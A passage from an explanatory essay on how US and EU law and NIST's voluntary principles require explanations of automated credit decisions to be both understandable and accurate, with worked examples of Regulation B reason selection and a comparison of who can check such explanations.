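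Accuracy also depends on how the lender picks the principal reasons. The official interpretations allow the lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 15 |
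| Existing debts | 20 | 26 | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 7 | 14 | 9 |

The first method gives length of residence as the main reason for the refusal, and the second gives her payment history. Both are correct because they compare her with different groups. If there were more factors and the notice listed only four reasons, the choice of method could determine which factors she is told about.

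Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network has no such points, so the lender needs another method, such as SHAP. Slack and colleagues showed that a biased model can be built so that SHAP doesn't reveal its bias.

In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB said that lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons when they use a model they cannot easily interpret. If they rely on a method that approximates the model after the fact, they must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. This comes closer to the accuracy-first view than anything in the EU texts, because the lender has to test the explanation method before relying on it. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its official interpretations, so withdrawing a circular does not change it.

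### Four principles from NIST

The US standards institute, NIST, separates the two demands most clearly. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) set out voluntary principles for AI systems in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*:

- The system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- The intended audience can understand the explanation.
- The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced an output, or how the system works.
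- The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The third principle is necessary because a system could satisfy the first two with an explanation that is clear but completely false. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this principle from task accuracy.

Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third principles can conflict. A detailed explanation may describe a system accurately but be of little use to some audiences, while a short, simple one may be easy to understand but incomplete. The conflict is mostly between clarity and completeness, rather than between clarity and truth. Instead of setting a single standard, they let explainers use different measures of accuracy for different audiences and purposes, since an engineer may need much more detail than a customer.

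Phillips and colleagues also compare machines with people, whose accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable. A bank employee who explains a refusal may sincerely give reasons that did not determine it. However, a bank can check an explanation of its model by rerunning the model with a different income, a test it cannot run on an employee. This difference weakens the objection that accurate explanations are too much to ask of machines when nobody asks them of people.

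### Who checks when the reader cannot

Laws and courts can require an explanation to be both accurate and accessible, mainly by requiring less than a full account of the model. Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a decision, Article 86 requires the main elements of the decision, and the Court of Justice accepts a statement of what would have changed one result. Explanations this narrow can be short and accurate, but they would not be enough for an auditor who had to know how the model treats everyone else.

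| | Must people understand it? | Must it be true of the system? | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Yes | Yes | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Article 86 | Yes | Not expressly | The article does not say |
| Regulation B | Yes, though bare factors are enough | Yes | Supervising agencies and courts |
| NIST's principles | Yes | Yes | Nobody in particular, since they are voluntary |

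The person who receives an explanation can often tell whether it is clear, but she can rarely check whether it is accurate, because she usually has no access to the model. The binding rules therefore rely on people who can demand that access. In the US, an applicant can sue, and lenders must generally keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months, so a court or agency can compare the stated reasons with the information the lender used.

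This protection works only if somebody asks for a check. CK could point to an unusually obvious contradiction, and an Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still explaining what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.
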